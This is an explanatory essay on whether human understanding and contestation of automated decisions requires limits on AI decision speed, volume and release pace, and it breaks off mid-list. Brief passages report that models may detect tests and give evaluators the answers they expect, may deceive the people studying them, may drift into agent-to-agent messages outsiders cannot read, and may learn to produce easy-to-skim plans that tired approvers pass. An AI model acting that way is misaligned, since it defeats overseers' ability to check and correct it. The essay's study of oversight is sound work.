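# Does keeping AI intelligible to people require limits on its pace?

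## What intelligibility means and how speed can defeat it

Companies and governments use automated systems, many of them built on artificial intelligence (AI), to decide who gets a loan, which posts stay online, which insurance claims to pay and which couriers may work. These systems can make decisions faster and in far greater numbers than people can follow. Their makers can also replace them before outsiders have worked out how they behave. Some writers conclude that people can keep understanding and challenging what AI does only if somebody limits its pace. Others think explanations, appeals or automated safeguards can make this possible without slowing anything down.

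In November 2020 the Texan delivery company Favor closed the account of a courier, Lucy M., alleging that she had not completed a delivery. She sent photographs and location data to show that she had, and Favor reinstated her a week later. Favor was her only source of income, and she fell behind on her rent. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), a study of platform work in the United States, recounts her case and describes such closures ("deactivations") as largely automated. Of 127 platform workers in Texas who answered a survey, 40 had lost access to an account at least once. About a third of those 40 got no explanation, and nearly half said that the company later cleared them. The survey did not use a random sample, so these proportions may not hold for other workers.

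Speed hurt Lucy M. because Favor closed her account before looking at her evidence, so she bore the consequences for the week it took to sort things out. A week's notice might have helped her, but a slower computer would not have.

### Intelligibility and contestability

*Intelligibility* is the degree to which a person can understand what a system did and why, well enough to use, correct or challenge it. *Contestability* is a person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. A decision can be intelligible without being contestable. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) describes a loan applicant who learns that the lender turned her down for a short credit history and too much debt. She still cannot check whether the lender had her data right, test whether a different figure would have changed the decision, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

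*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability more narrowly, as giving the affected person enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke the decision. This definition leaves out whether anyone with authority responds, which matters a great deal to a courier. On either definition, contesting differs from *recourse*, which is advice on how to get a better answer next time, such as telling an applicant that one more internship would have got them to the interview. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), the difference is that someone seeking recourse accepts the decision as correct, while someone contesting it believes it is wrong.

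*Interpretability*, unlike intelligibility, usually refers to research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes interpretability, which is explanation for theorists, from explainability, which is explanation for ordinary people. A laboratory could learn a great deal about a model's internals without helping a courier understand why their account was closed.

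### Who has to understand what

Lucy M. needed to understand a single decision. Even if she knew that a system was right 99 times in 100, she would not know whether it was right in her case. A city official deciding whether Favor's software was fit for use would instead need to know how it behaves in general, such as how often it wrongly closes accounts, and whose. Huang and Grote also make this distinction. Contesting a decision starts from one person's case, whereas experts have to produce evidence of reliability from a track record over many cases.

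People may also have to keep up with a succession of systems. In May 2022, the grocery delivery platform Instacart changed its rules for ranking workers, giving priority to anyone with a customer rating of at least 4.7. In July, according to Human Rights Watch, it changed them again and gave the highest priority to those who also completed the most deliveries. A worker who had figured out the May rule had about two months to use that knowledge. Large AI models make keeping up much harder because there can be so much to study for each one. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, observes that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 came with a 100-page technical paper and a 60-page account of its risks, while OpenAI kept the training data secret.

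What counts as understanding depends on who is asking. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, listed six roles around a machine learning system, including the operators who run it, the people who act on its output, those whom its decisions affect and the examiners who audit it. For questions of pace, three groups matter most:

- **The person affected** needs the reasons for one decision, in plain words, while there is still something to save.
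- **The official or operator in charge** needs to notice an error in time to stop it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and the loop can fail simply because the people in it lack reaction time.
- **The public** needs to judge whether those who govern through these systems do so legitimately. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement: reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that their governors have proper authority. He adds that merely feeling that one understands is not enough.

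A rule that helps one group may do nothing for another. Two weeks' notice before a deactivation helps the courier but gives the public very little information. A year between model releases gives journalists and regulators time to study a system, but it doesn't keep the courier from losing her account overnight.

### Four kinds of pace

A *pace limit* is any rule that holds back how fast or how often an AI system acts, or how soon its maker releases it. The word "speed" covers at least four different quantities in these debates:

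- *Decision speed* is the time a system takes to reach and carry out one decision.
- *Decision volume* is the number of decisions it makes in a given period.
- *Delay before effect* is a set interval between a decision and its consequences, during which people can review or challenge it.
- *Release pace* is how quickly makers put new or changed systems into use.

Software can decide to deactivate a worker's account in a fraction of a second, but the decision can take effect weeks later, giving the worker time to answer. Under the City of Seattle's *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights (ABWDR) Ordinance*, in force since January 2025, a platform must give a worker 14 days' notice before most deactivations, with its reasons and the records it relied on. The platform may still act immediately after egregious misconduct or where the law requires it.

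A slow system can also produce an enormous volume of output. Suppose an AI agent takes an hour to process each benefit claim, longer than many human caseworkers would. A million copies running in parallel would process a million claims an hour. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, make this point about AI agents that write software, noting that output grows by adding agents in parallel and splitting up tasks, without any one agent working faster. Release pace can vary independently of both speed and volume. A platform can run the same spam filter on billions of messages for five years, and a laboratory can release a new version of a model every month even if hardly anyone uses it.

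### How many reviewers

The volume of decisions matters because people have to check them. *Review capacity* is the number of decisions that the available people can properly examine in a given period. Romanchuk and Bondar compare the rate at which decisions needing approval arrive, G, with the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them, H. While G stays at or below H, the reviewer can understand each decision and answer for it. As G rises past H, the time per decision shrinks. Beyond some multiple of H, which they call τ, the reviewer no longer has enough time to work out what each decision does, and approval becomes a formality. They give no value for τ and say that it varies with the difficulty of the decisions, the reviewer's expertise and the tools. They argue that a threshold exists because human time is limited, but they provide no measurements to support this.

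The staffing side of the problem reduces to one line:

**reviewers needed = decisions per day × seconds per review ÷ working seconds per reviewer**

If a system makes 1,000,000 decisions a day and each takes five minutes to review, a reviewer working six hours a day can review 72 of them. Reviewing every decision would take about 13,900 people (1,000,000 ÷ 72), and reviewing a random 1% would take about 139.

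A million a day is a modest figure for a large online system. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* collects the content moderation decisions that platforms must report under the EU's Digital Services Act. It shows 3.8 billion decisions over 180 days, or about 21 million a day, 43% of them fully automated. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 294,000 people. Five minutes is generous for a short video, but the gap remains even with much shorter reviews. Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads under the same law in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. Spending thirty seconds on each of those automated removals would take about 750 full-time reviewers, whereas TikTok had added 64 moderators in the EU.

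Health insurance shows what can happen when people still sign off decisions but spend almost no time on them. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months through a system called PXDX, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged mismatches between a test and a diagnosis, and the doctors signed off the denials in batches. In total, they spent about 100 hours on them. In a later article, which the doctors' group PNHP reposted, ProPublica found that Cigna allotted four minutes to a request for advance approval of treatment, and that some of its doctors thought this was too short to do the job well. At that rate, the same denials would have taken about 20,000 hours. Cigna Healthcare (2023) replied that PXDX is simple code-matching software and uses no AI, that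 it runs only after the patient has had the treatment, and that its denials make up less than 1% of all claims. Those points bear on how much harm the system did, but they don't change how little time the doctors spent on each denial.

Reviewers who do get a few seconds or minutes may still check badly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents outpace their overseers, and lists several ways scrutiny weakens. One is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Repeated approval requests also tire people until they approve by reflex, and over the years they may lose the skill to judge the work. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that automated tests can make this worse, because a busy reviewer sees that the tests passed and stops reading the code.

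The formula includes neither the speed of each decision nor the delay before it takes effect. Slowing each decision does not reduce the reviewers' work if more copies of the system make up the difference, and if every case still needs review, a two-week delay just lengthens the queue. Delay helps when it gives the people affected time to identify the cases worth examining. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. If 5% of a million decisions a day were challenged, about 700 reviewers could handle the challenges at five minutes each. The weakness of relying on appeals is that people also fail to appeal because they are busy or never learn that they can.

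### The argument for limits, premise by premise

The case for pace limits has four premises:

1. People must be able to understand and contest what AI systems do, at least where the consequences are serious.
2. Understanding and contesting take human time.
3. They must happen before the harm occurs.
4. No tool, sample or later remedy can replace them.

If all four hold, AI must not act faster than people can understand and contest what it does. The argument also needs an assumption about staffing, because an organisation could hire more reviewers instead of slowing down. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* explains why few organisations do this: one more automated decision costs almost nothing, while each disputed one needs individual attention. A rule could let an organisation choose between hiring and slowing down by allowing it to make as many decisions as it has the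 staff to review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) similarly proposes limiting the material entering review so that it never exceeds capacity. This would still limit pace, but the limit would rise as the organisation hired more reviewers.

Supporters of slowing automated decisions accept all four premises for important decisions. Those who want to slow the release of new AI systems also accept them, but apply them to whole systems, which outsiders may need months to study.

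People who think explanation and appeal are enough deny that understanding has to come before the harm. Their view holds up better when the harm can be repaired later. Nick van Terheyden, ProPublica's main example, had a $350 blood test that Cigna refused to cover, and an outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Because he had already had the test and Cigna eventually paid, the late remedy repaired most of the damage. Keegan Lee, a courier in WageIndicator's *Real stories of unfair deactivation*, lost his DoorDash account after failing a facial recognition check. His appeal took three months, during which his earnings fell from $350 a week to $225 and he borrowed money for budget hotels. Reopening the account could not undo the hardship of those months.

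Some people think other safeguards can replace human review of each decision in fast systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests automated checks, bounded permissions and separate authorisation for the actions with the greatest potential impact. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest making someone responsible for a batch of decisions or a whole system. In the United Nations University's *Rational Opacity*, Tshilidzi Marwala thinks that scale and speed make ordinary contestation "largely illusory". He does not ask for slower machines, because he argues that AI powerful enough to make consequential decisions is also powerful enough to scrutinise them. *Flow-by-Flow* raises the objection that an AI judge inherits the same risk of error that the review was meant to contain. Whether this objection rules out AI review depends on how much the judge's mistakes overlap with those of the system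 it reviews.

Few people reject outright the claim that understanding takes human time, though better tools might shorten that time. A counterfactual explanation ("the bank would have approved the loan if your income were $5,000 higher") is easy to generate and takes seconds to read. Huang and Grote doubt that it helps a person much, because it is a poor way to detect errors in the data or the computation. Against the opening premise, some philosophers hold that a good track record can justify relying on an opaque model, and some critics of a right to explanation say that such a right holds algorithms to a standard that human institutions do not meet. Huang and Grote report both views but still treat the ability to contest decisions as central to human agency.

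If the argument is sound, pace limits are necessary, but they are not sufficient. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a reviewer needs usable evidence, authority and a means of changing the outcome as well as time. Slowing down a secret system does not make it less secret. Stewart examined 168 legal cases over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, challengers with some access to evidence won 101 of 109, and those without won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, so it does not measure how much evidence would help everyone else. Even full access to evidence was not enough in six cases against online platforms. The challengers lost all six because American law shields platforms from liability.

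Refuting the claim that intelligibility requires a pace limit therefore takes a fast, high-volume system whose decisions people manage to understand and contest in time, not a case where a pace limit failed to produce understanding. European content moderation is a candidate. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Appeals can evidently work at that scale, but the figures do not cover how long users waited or how many wrong decisions nobody appealed.

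## The case for slowing automated decisions

### Criticism that comes too late

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned about fast machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but doubted that they would understand it in time. A machine can finish its task long before anyone works out how it did so, and by then criticism is useless. He compared this to driving, where a car may hit a wall before the driver can notice the danger and stop.

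Wiener pointed out that people need feedback on what a machine is doing before they can correct it, so an off switch alone does not give them control. He compared people without that feedback to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he can't sense his body's position. The operator of a very fast machine may likewise have a working switch and not know when to use it. Wiener's other example was an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. The factory is slow by a computer's standards, but unsold bottles pile up before the owner hears about them.

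Wiener wanted human understanding of machines to develop in step with their performance, but he did not conclude that machines should run slower. If a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to step in, he wanted its makers to be quite sure they had given it the right purpose. The case for limiting decision speed starts from the suspicion that makers can rarely be that sure.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* four months later. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote.

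Samuel's argument that machines have no will is a good answer to the fear that they will develop desires of their own, but it doesn't address the point about time. The bottle factory has no will either and does exactly what its owner told it to do, but a machine following a bad instruction does more damage the faster it runs. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears largely unjustified, and listed the computer's million-fold speed advantage over the brain among its strengths.

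### Cybernetic gaps and ethical gaps

In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split Wiener's worry into two problems. He began with control. A controller measures something, works out a response and acts, so any delay means acting on old information. Someone steering a boat who reacts late will oversteer, and the boat will sway back and forth. If the delay grows relative to the time the controlled system takes to change, the controller can lose track altogether and become worse than useless. If the controller and the system speed up equally, control is unaffected. A *cybernetic gap* opens when computation speeds up but the people or institutions controlling it do not.

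A simple sum shows what such a gap can cost:

**harm before intervention = harmful actions per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to act)**

Suppose a faulty system wrongly closes 50 accounts a minute, and its operators need 20 minutes to notice, 8 to decide what to do and 2 to stop it. By then, the system will have closed 1,500 accounts. Slowing it to 5 closures a minute would cut that to 150. But there are alternatives even in a case like this, where a speed limit works well. An alarm that goes off after one minute would cut the total to 550 without slowing the system.

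Sandberg's *ethical gap* is harder to close with an alarm, because people have to decide what a system should aim for, and they have to make sense of new situations and argue about them. They do this at human speed, however fast the machines are. Sandberg gives the example of a nuclear missile, which takes about 30 minutes to travel between Moscow and Washington, long enough for a telephone call, but only about 5 minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. He also describes drone pilots, who become the slowest part of a fast system. They take the blame for both poor performance and morally questionable actions, even though acting responsibly takes time.

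A second machine can monitor the first at machine speed, which may close a cybernetic gap. But someone must still decide what counts as an error, and people who cannot follow the first machine will struggle to check the second. Sandberg calls this a delegation problem.

Sandberg also explains why companies may not slow down voluntarily. In a market where the fastest firm takes most of the gains, speed can matter more than quality, and a firm that pauses for human review loses business to one that doesn't. People also slow down any process they take part in, which gives engineers a reason to remove them. A rule that binds every competitor removes at least the first of these pressures. Sandberg thinks governments can certainly impose speed limits on particular activities, though he doubts that they can control the growth of technology in general. He also doesn't assume that waiting is safe,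 because if the present situation is dangerous, delay prolongs it.

### Speed as a problem for law

Speed also poses a problem for law, because many legal rules rely on how long things used to take. Chesterman (2020), in *Move Fast and Break Things*, gives the example of divorce records. These were nominally public, but a person's employer was unlikely ever to see them when they were kept on paper in a government office. That protection disappeared once governments made such records searchable online, although they were legally no more public than before.

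Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, treats speed separately from autonomy (a system acting without human direction) and opacity (people being unable to see how it works). A simple, fully disclosed program can still break a rule written for slower actors. He sorts the resulting harms into three kinds:

- **Uncontainable.** Information crosses borders faster than courts or platforms can respond. After violence in India linked to false rumours on WhatsApp, the company in 2019 limited how many accounts a user could forward a message to.
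- **Unstoppable.** Trading programs can move a market before anyone can halt them.
- **Undetectable.** If sellers' programs match every price cut instantly, cutting prices wins no customers, and prices can settle at a high level without anybody agreeing to fix them. Investigators looking for a conspiracy may find no communication at all.

Some proposed remedies are simply delays. Chesterman cites Paolo Siciliani's suggestion of a 12-hour lag on price adjustments in certain online marketplaces. Sellers would again have a reason to cut prices, because they could win customers before rivals responded. Chesterman also notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants AI systems in conflict zones to operate at "human speed".

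Chesterman himself is sceptical of slowing automated decisions, though he concedes that it may be the only way to keep using regulatory tools built for people. It risks destroying what makes fast systems valuable, and he calls it unsustainable because processing power is unlikely to stop growing soon. In his 2020 paper, he calls existing measures such as trading halts "unlikely" to address all the problems of speed, and in a later book chapter, *Speed* (2021), he says they will not. He expects societies to need new rules and institutions, with AI helping to investigate breaches and uphold the law.

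Chesterman's point about lost value is serious, and emergency systems are the best example. The point about processing power seems weaker, because faster chips do not shorten a notice period such as the 14 days that Seattle's couriers get. The argument counts against slowing computation itself, but most proposals for slowing decisions would delay their effects or limit their number.

### Four ways to slow a decision

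Delaying an automated decision before it takes effect gives the person affected time to find a document or an adviser while they still have the income or the account. The delay doesn't help people who do not know it has started, cannot understand the notice or have nobody to send their evidence to. It makes most sense for decisions that take something away, such as stopping a benefit. A rule that slowed every decision would hurt many of the people it was meant to protect, because a two-week delay would also make a family waiting for a benefit to start go two more weeks without it.

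Minimum review times protect against bulk approval. If reviewers had to keep each file open for four minutes before approving it, Cigna's doctors could not have signed off denials at 1.2 seconds each, and a reviewer working six hours a day could approve at most 90 files. But a reviewer can leave a file open without paying attention to it, and a minimum that is generous for a simple case is too short for a hard one.

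Employers could watch for this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests tracking whether reviews get faster while approval rates stay the same, or whether reviews take no longer as the work becomes more complex. The paper acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes, and that a measure tends to stop measuring what it should once it becomes a target.

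**Rate limits** restrict how many actions a system can take in a given time. They suit AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps with little direction. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a guide based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) warn that agents move fast and act across many systems at once, so a small mistake can cascade. A rate limit gives people more time to step in before the damage grows. If someone takes five minutes to notice that an agent is wrongly editing records, an agent making 600 edits a minute will have damaged 3,000 records, while one limited to 6 a minute will have damaged 30.

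A rate limit counts actions, but actions differ greatly in their effects. Deleting a company's only customer database may take a single command. An agent can also pack a thousand changes into one script, and an operator can run a hundred agents, each within its own limit. The limit therefore has to cover all the agents together and count the changes they make as well as the commands they issue. A single disastrous command needs a different safeguard, such as the *action gating* that Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which an agent must get explicit verification before it takes a consequential path. This delays high-stakes actions while letting routine work run at full speed.

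**Circuit breakers** halt activity automatically when it crosses a threshold fixed in advance, as stock exchanges do when prices fall too far. They protect against runaway failures that happen too fast for people to stop by hand. Sandberg explains that a breaker produces false alarms if its threshold can be crossed when nothing is wrong, and gives people a false sense of security if something can go wrong without crossing it.

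A benefits agency could halt its automated system whenever daily terminations reach double the usual number. That would catch a corrupted data file that cut off thousands of people overnight, but not a system that wrongly cut off 50 disabled claimants every day, because those errors would be part of the usual number. Halting the system also doesn't identify the cause of the errors. Unless the agency is required to find the cause before restarting, the halt only postpones the damage.

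### Tying decisions to the capacity to hear appeals

None of these rules requires an organisation to hire more reviewers, but a cap tied to review capacity makes growth depend on hiring them. Stanford Law School offers a test of whether review is keeping up, called accountability elasticity, which is the degree to which the capacity to explain, challenge and correct decisions grows with the system's output. With a cap, an organisation that wants to use a system a hundred times as much must first decide who will review the extra decisions. The blog post *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* (2026) reports that guidance from Britain's data protection regulator already calls for human reviewers to have manageable caseloads, and a cap would specify how many cases that means.

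Consider an agency whose software sends notices ending people's benefits. It has 20 reviewers, each working six hours a day, and an appeal takes 45 minutes. Together they have 120 hours, enough for 160 appeals. If 5% of recipients appeal, the agency can send 3,200 notices a day without building up a backlog:

**maximum notices per day = (reviewers × hours each) ÷ (hours per appeal × share who appeal)**

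If the reviewers had to examine every notice for 45 minutes, the maximum would be 160. Everything therefore depends on how many recipients appeal:

| Share who appeal | Maximum notices per day |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16,000 |
| 2% | 8,000 |
| 5% | 3,200 |
| 10% | 1,600 |
| 20% | 800 |

Even a rise in the appeal rate from 5% to 6% would lower the maximum from 3,200 notices a day to about 2,670. The agency also learns the true rate late. Suppose it expects 5%, sends 3,200 notices a day, and appeals take 20 working days to arrive. It will have sent 64,000 notices before the first appeals come in. If the real rate is 10%, those notices will produce 6,400 appeals instead of 3,200, and the extra ones will take the whole staff another 20 working days. A cautious agency would start well below its calculated maximum and increase the daily number as appeals came in.

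A worse weakness is that the agency can raise its cap by treating people badly. If it makes the appeal form so confusing that only 2.5% of recipients complete it, the formula allows 6,400 notices a day. Rushing each hearing to finish in half the time has the same effect. A low appeal rate raises the cap equally whether the decisions are accurate or people are discouraged from appealing.

A regulator could weaken this incentive by fixing the minimum time for a hearing and calculating the cap as if at least 5% of people appealed, even if fewer did. It could also require the agency to spend a quarter of its review hours on a random sample of unchallenged notices. That would leave capacity for 120 appeals a day and lower the cap to 2,400 notices, but the 40 daily spot checks would begin to show whether people who didn't appeal agreed with the decisions.

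### Making approvers think before they see the answer

All the arithmetic so far depends on reviewers doing a proper review when they have enough time. Mitchell and colleagues think this becomes less likely the longer people work with AI. They draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practised and less aware its operator is when something goes wrong. They argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the attention, judgement and expertise that oversight requires. This may also make the agents worse. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent can learn to produce confident plans that are easy to skim.

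If they are right, giving a tired reviewer more time may just produce slower agreement when the machine's recommendation is already on the screen. So they would change how the reviewer uses the time. Under *pre-commitment*, reviewers record their own view before they see the system's. In the benefits agency, a reviewer would read the claimant's file, write down whether to continue the payments and why, and only then see that the software recommended ending them. This keeps the software's answer from anchoring the reviewer's and gives the agency a record of every disagreement. *Reasoning probes* serve a similar purpose at high-stakes moments. They are questions for the approver, such as what assumption the approval rests on.

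Pre-commitment protects independent judgement, but reviewers who must reach a view from scratch save little time by having the software. It therefore slows decisions even though it sets no time limit. It can also become a formality, because people who write reasons forty times a day will develop stock phrases, and some will ask a chatbot to write them. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users tend to dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance on AI.

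They also suggest that an organisation plant known errors, which they call *canaries*, among the cases and count how many the reviewers catch, to check whether any of this is working. Unlike a minimum review time, this count measures whether reviewers notice errors. A reviewer who misses the canaries gets a break, a different task or retraining.

Mitchell and colleagues took pre-commitment and reasoning probes from earlier research and did not test their collection of measures on people overseeing agents. Others have not done that testing either. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers working with agents, describes most work on AI oversight as either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. The case for making people state their reasons first is plausible, and doing so addresses a failure that extra time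 alone would not. It is still unclear how well this would work for a reviewer on their three-hundredth file in a busy benefits office.

### Systems that help only because they are fast

Some automated systems have to act faster than a person can, and requiring human approval for them would kill people. Automatic emergency braking exists because drivers react too slowly, so it addresses the accident that Wiener described. Sandberg gives two more examples. An airbag's control unit decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, and Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them.

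Supporters of pace limits should concede that airbags have to fire without human review. No reviewer could catch a mistake in 30 milliseconds, so delay would do great harm and no good. People can still understand an airbag, because its job is narrow and engineers can crash-test it before it goes on sale. They can also investigate afterwards if it fires at the wrong moment. They cannot contest the individual decision before it takes effect, but nobody in a crash would want to wait for that.

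The concession narrows the argument without defeating it. Delay is worthwhile when review would prevent more harm than waiting causes, so the case for it has to be made separately for each kind of decision. Suppose the benefits agency sends 1,000 termination notices, of which 100 are wrong, and a two-week delay lets reviewers catch half of those errors. The delay spares 50 households a wrongful loss of income, but the agency pays two more weeks of benefits to 900 households that no longer qualify, or 18 for each household spared. The delay may be worthwhile if a wrongful termination leads to eviction, but it may not be if the result is only a small payment arriving late. A more accurate system would further weaken the case for delay.

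Automated decisions can often be both fast and open to review. Wiener warned about actions that are fast *and* irrevocable, but many urgent decisions don't need to be irrevocable. A bank that suspects fraud can freeze a card at once and unfreeze it after a phone call. The customer then has a chance to object before the bank does anything permanent, such as closing the account.

This works only if the review comes quickly. For decisions like the one that closed Keegan Lee's DoorDash account, the most useful time limit may be a deadline for the company's reviewers, with the account reopening automatically if they miss it.

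## The case for slowing the release of new AI systems

A reviewer who has an hour to decide whether to reopen a courier's account needs to know how the software tends to go wrong, for instance that its face check often fails in poor light. Much of that knowledge becomes useless when the maker changes the system, as Instacart's workers found when the company revised its ranking rules again after two months. This supports a separate argument for pace limits, about how soon a system is replaced rather than how fast it makes decisions. If each generation is released before anyone understands the last, regulators, courts and users will always be studying outdated software.

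### Why more reviewers would not be enough

An organisation with too many decisions to review can hire more reviewers, but hiring does less to speed up the study of a new AI system, because some of the system's effects take time to appear. A hospital can test a tumour-detection model on a thousand old scans in an afternoon, but it needs months of ordinary use to find out whether its radiologists have stopped looking closely at the scans themselves.

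Suppose a laboratory releases a new generation every four months, and one independent team needs six months to review each. The team finishes reviewing the first generation two months after the second has come out. Each later review finishes two months further behind, so the fourth is done a full year after that generation's release, when the laboratory is already releasing its seventh. A second team would stop the queue from growing, but each review would still take six months, so every generation would still have a successor before its review was finished. Finishing each review before the next release would require either a faster method of review or a slower pace of release.

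The strength of this argument depends on how much knowledge of one generation of AI systems applies to the next. If the fifth generation behaves like the fourth apart from a few known changes, reviewers can concentrate on those changes and finish sooner. The argument is strongest when a new generation behaves in ways that nobody predicted from the old one, or when AI systems help to build their successors. In the second case, one system's mistakes may carry over to the next. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, warn that flaws in AI-produced research can pass into a newly trained model, where they may go unnoticed and where fixing them means retraining the model.

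*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) applies similar reasoning to research. If AI produces findings faster than people can absorb them, the share of verified findings that anyone understands will fall. Researchers who can absorb 100 findings a year understand half of an output of 200 but only a quarter of an output of 400, though they learn just as much. The paper recommends that publications state whether any human can explain the result, and that people focus on the findings whose failure would have the worst consequences. It does not conclude that AI should produce less, and it accepts that researchers may sometimes skip understanding altogether when a faster result would save many lives.

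Delaying a release can do harm, just as delaying a single decision can, because the new model may make fewer mistakes than the old one. A fixed gap between all releases is therefore hard to defend. It makes more sense to base the wait on how much has changed and how much harm a misunderstood system could do.

### A closing window

In a June 2026 editorial in *Science*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argue that the window in which people can still understand AI is narrowing. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* describes the trends behind their concern. AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, in cycles that can outpace human understanding. People can see that the results improve but find it harder to explain why, which Horvitz and West call *operational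 opacity*. AI agents also communicate with one another, and their messages may drift away from human language and reasoning. The agents' behaviour would then remain coherent within the group but become hard for outsiders to interpret, which Horvitz and West call *interactional opacity*.

Another trend is towards agents that work alongside the same people for long periods. These agents can build detailed models of a user's preferences and fears, so they gather more information about people while people know less about them. Testing may not correct this, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and could give the answers evaluators expect. Another worry in the editorial is that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026), a philosophical essay on the editorial, quotes in full its sentence on the danger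 of depending on "systems that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide".

Horvitz and West's warning is urgent, but they mainly ask for research and better tests, and neither TechRadar nor the essay reports any call for a slowdown. They want any system that helps build other systems to produce explanations and supporting information that people can examine. They also want researchers to study groups of interacting agents, encourage communication that humans can follow, and supplement standard benchmarks with tests that look more like real use. They think partial understanding is worth having if it helps people catch risks early, and they don't expect anyone to understand every parameter.

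A supporter of slower releases can still use the editorial's premise that the window for understanding AI systems is narrowing. If it is narrowing because systems are becoming more capable, spacing out releases gives researchers more time with systems they can still follow. If it is narrowing because people are losing interest, a delay would do little, and might give them longer to get used to a system they never question. Faster research could also keep the window open without any delay. The editorial's warning therefore supports a slowdown only if research can't speed up enough, which requires separate evidence.

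Extra time may also stop helping at some point, if models become so advanced that another six months of study would make little difference. A researcher at a leading laboratory, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), listed three milestones in people losing their understanding of how models work. One is being unable to understand how a model works at all. Another is a model that no longer uses *visible reasoning*, the written steps it produces before it answers. The last is a model whose achievements are so far beyond people that it could not explain them even if it tried its best, just as a ten-year-old could not follow an explanation of how today's language models work.

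This suggests using the time before that point, and also that a review can be valuable even if it fails. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises the possibility that being unable to understand an advanced system is itself useful to know. If a team studies a model for six months and still cannot explain some dangerous behaviour, the laboratory has a reason to withhold the model. However, the paper doubts that anyone could be confident they understood a system well enough, partly because the system might deceive the people studying it.

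### The Pope on slower adoption

Pope Leo XIV asks for slowness more directly in *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), an encyclical, or formal letter on church teaching, with a long passage on AI. Leo observes that even the designers have only a limited understanding of how these systems work. Developers create a framework in which the intelligence "grows", so basic facts about its internal workings remain unknown. He concludes that the world needs more scientific research alongside moral and spiritual discernment.

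He then argues that "a slower pace in adopting AI" is sometimes right and is a form of care for humanity, because technology tends to grow faster than the awareness, norms, safeguards and institutions that could govern it. He also calls for political involvement that can slow things down when everything is accelerating, so that communities can still take part and ask questions.

Leo writes about adoption rather than release. A hospital can take its time choosing AI systems while laboratories release a new model every month, but it would still be choosing among systems that outsiders hardly understand. Leo comes closest to addressing the pace of development when he speaks of "disarming" AI, by which he means freeing it from the race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets. He gives moral reasons for wanting time, but no interval or threshold, and no evidence of how much time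 would help.

Leo fears that institutions will hand decisions about employment, credit, public services and even reputation entirely to automated systems, which are incapable of mercy or of hope that people can change. If nobody is responsible for such a decision, the exclusion looks neutral and becomes hard to object to. He believes that a system that excludes people without the possibility of appeal contradicts human dignity by its design, even before anyone misuses it. He wants identifiable people to justify and monitor decisions and, where necessary, to challenge them and repair the harm.

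A benefits agency that postponed its new software for a year would meet that standard only if it used the year to set up a way to appeal.

### Two clocks

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether the checking of AI systems is keeping up with the building of them. It separates two problems that are easy to confuse. People may not understand what they have built, which might be a limit of current science. People may also build systems faster than anyone can check them, which the paper argues is a choice, because checking takes time that the race between laboratories does not allow. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing the kind of decisions the paper discusses.

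They want each laboratory to publish two durations for every new generation:

- *Time to build* runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release.
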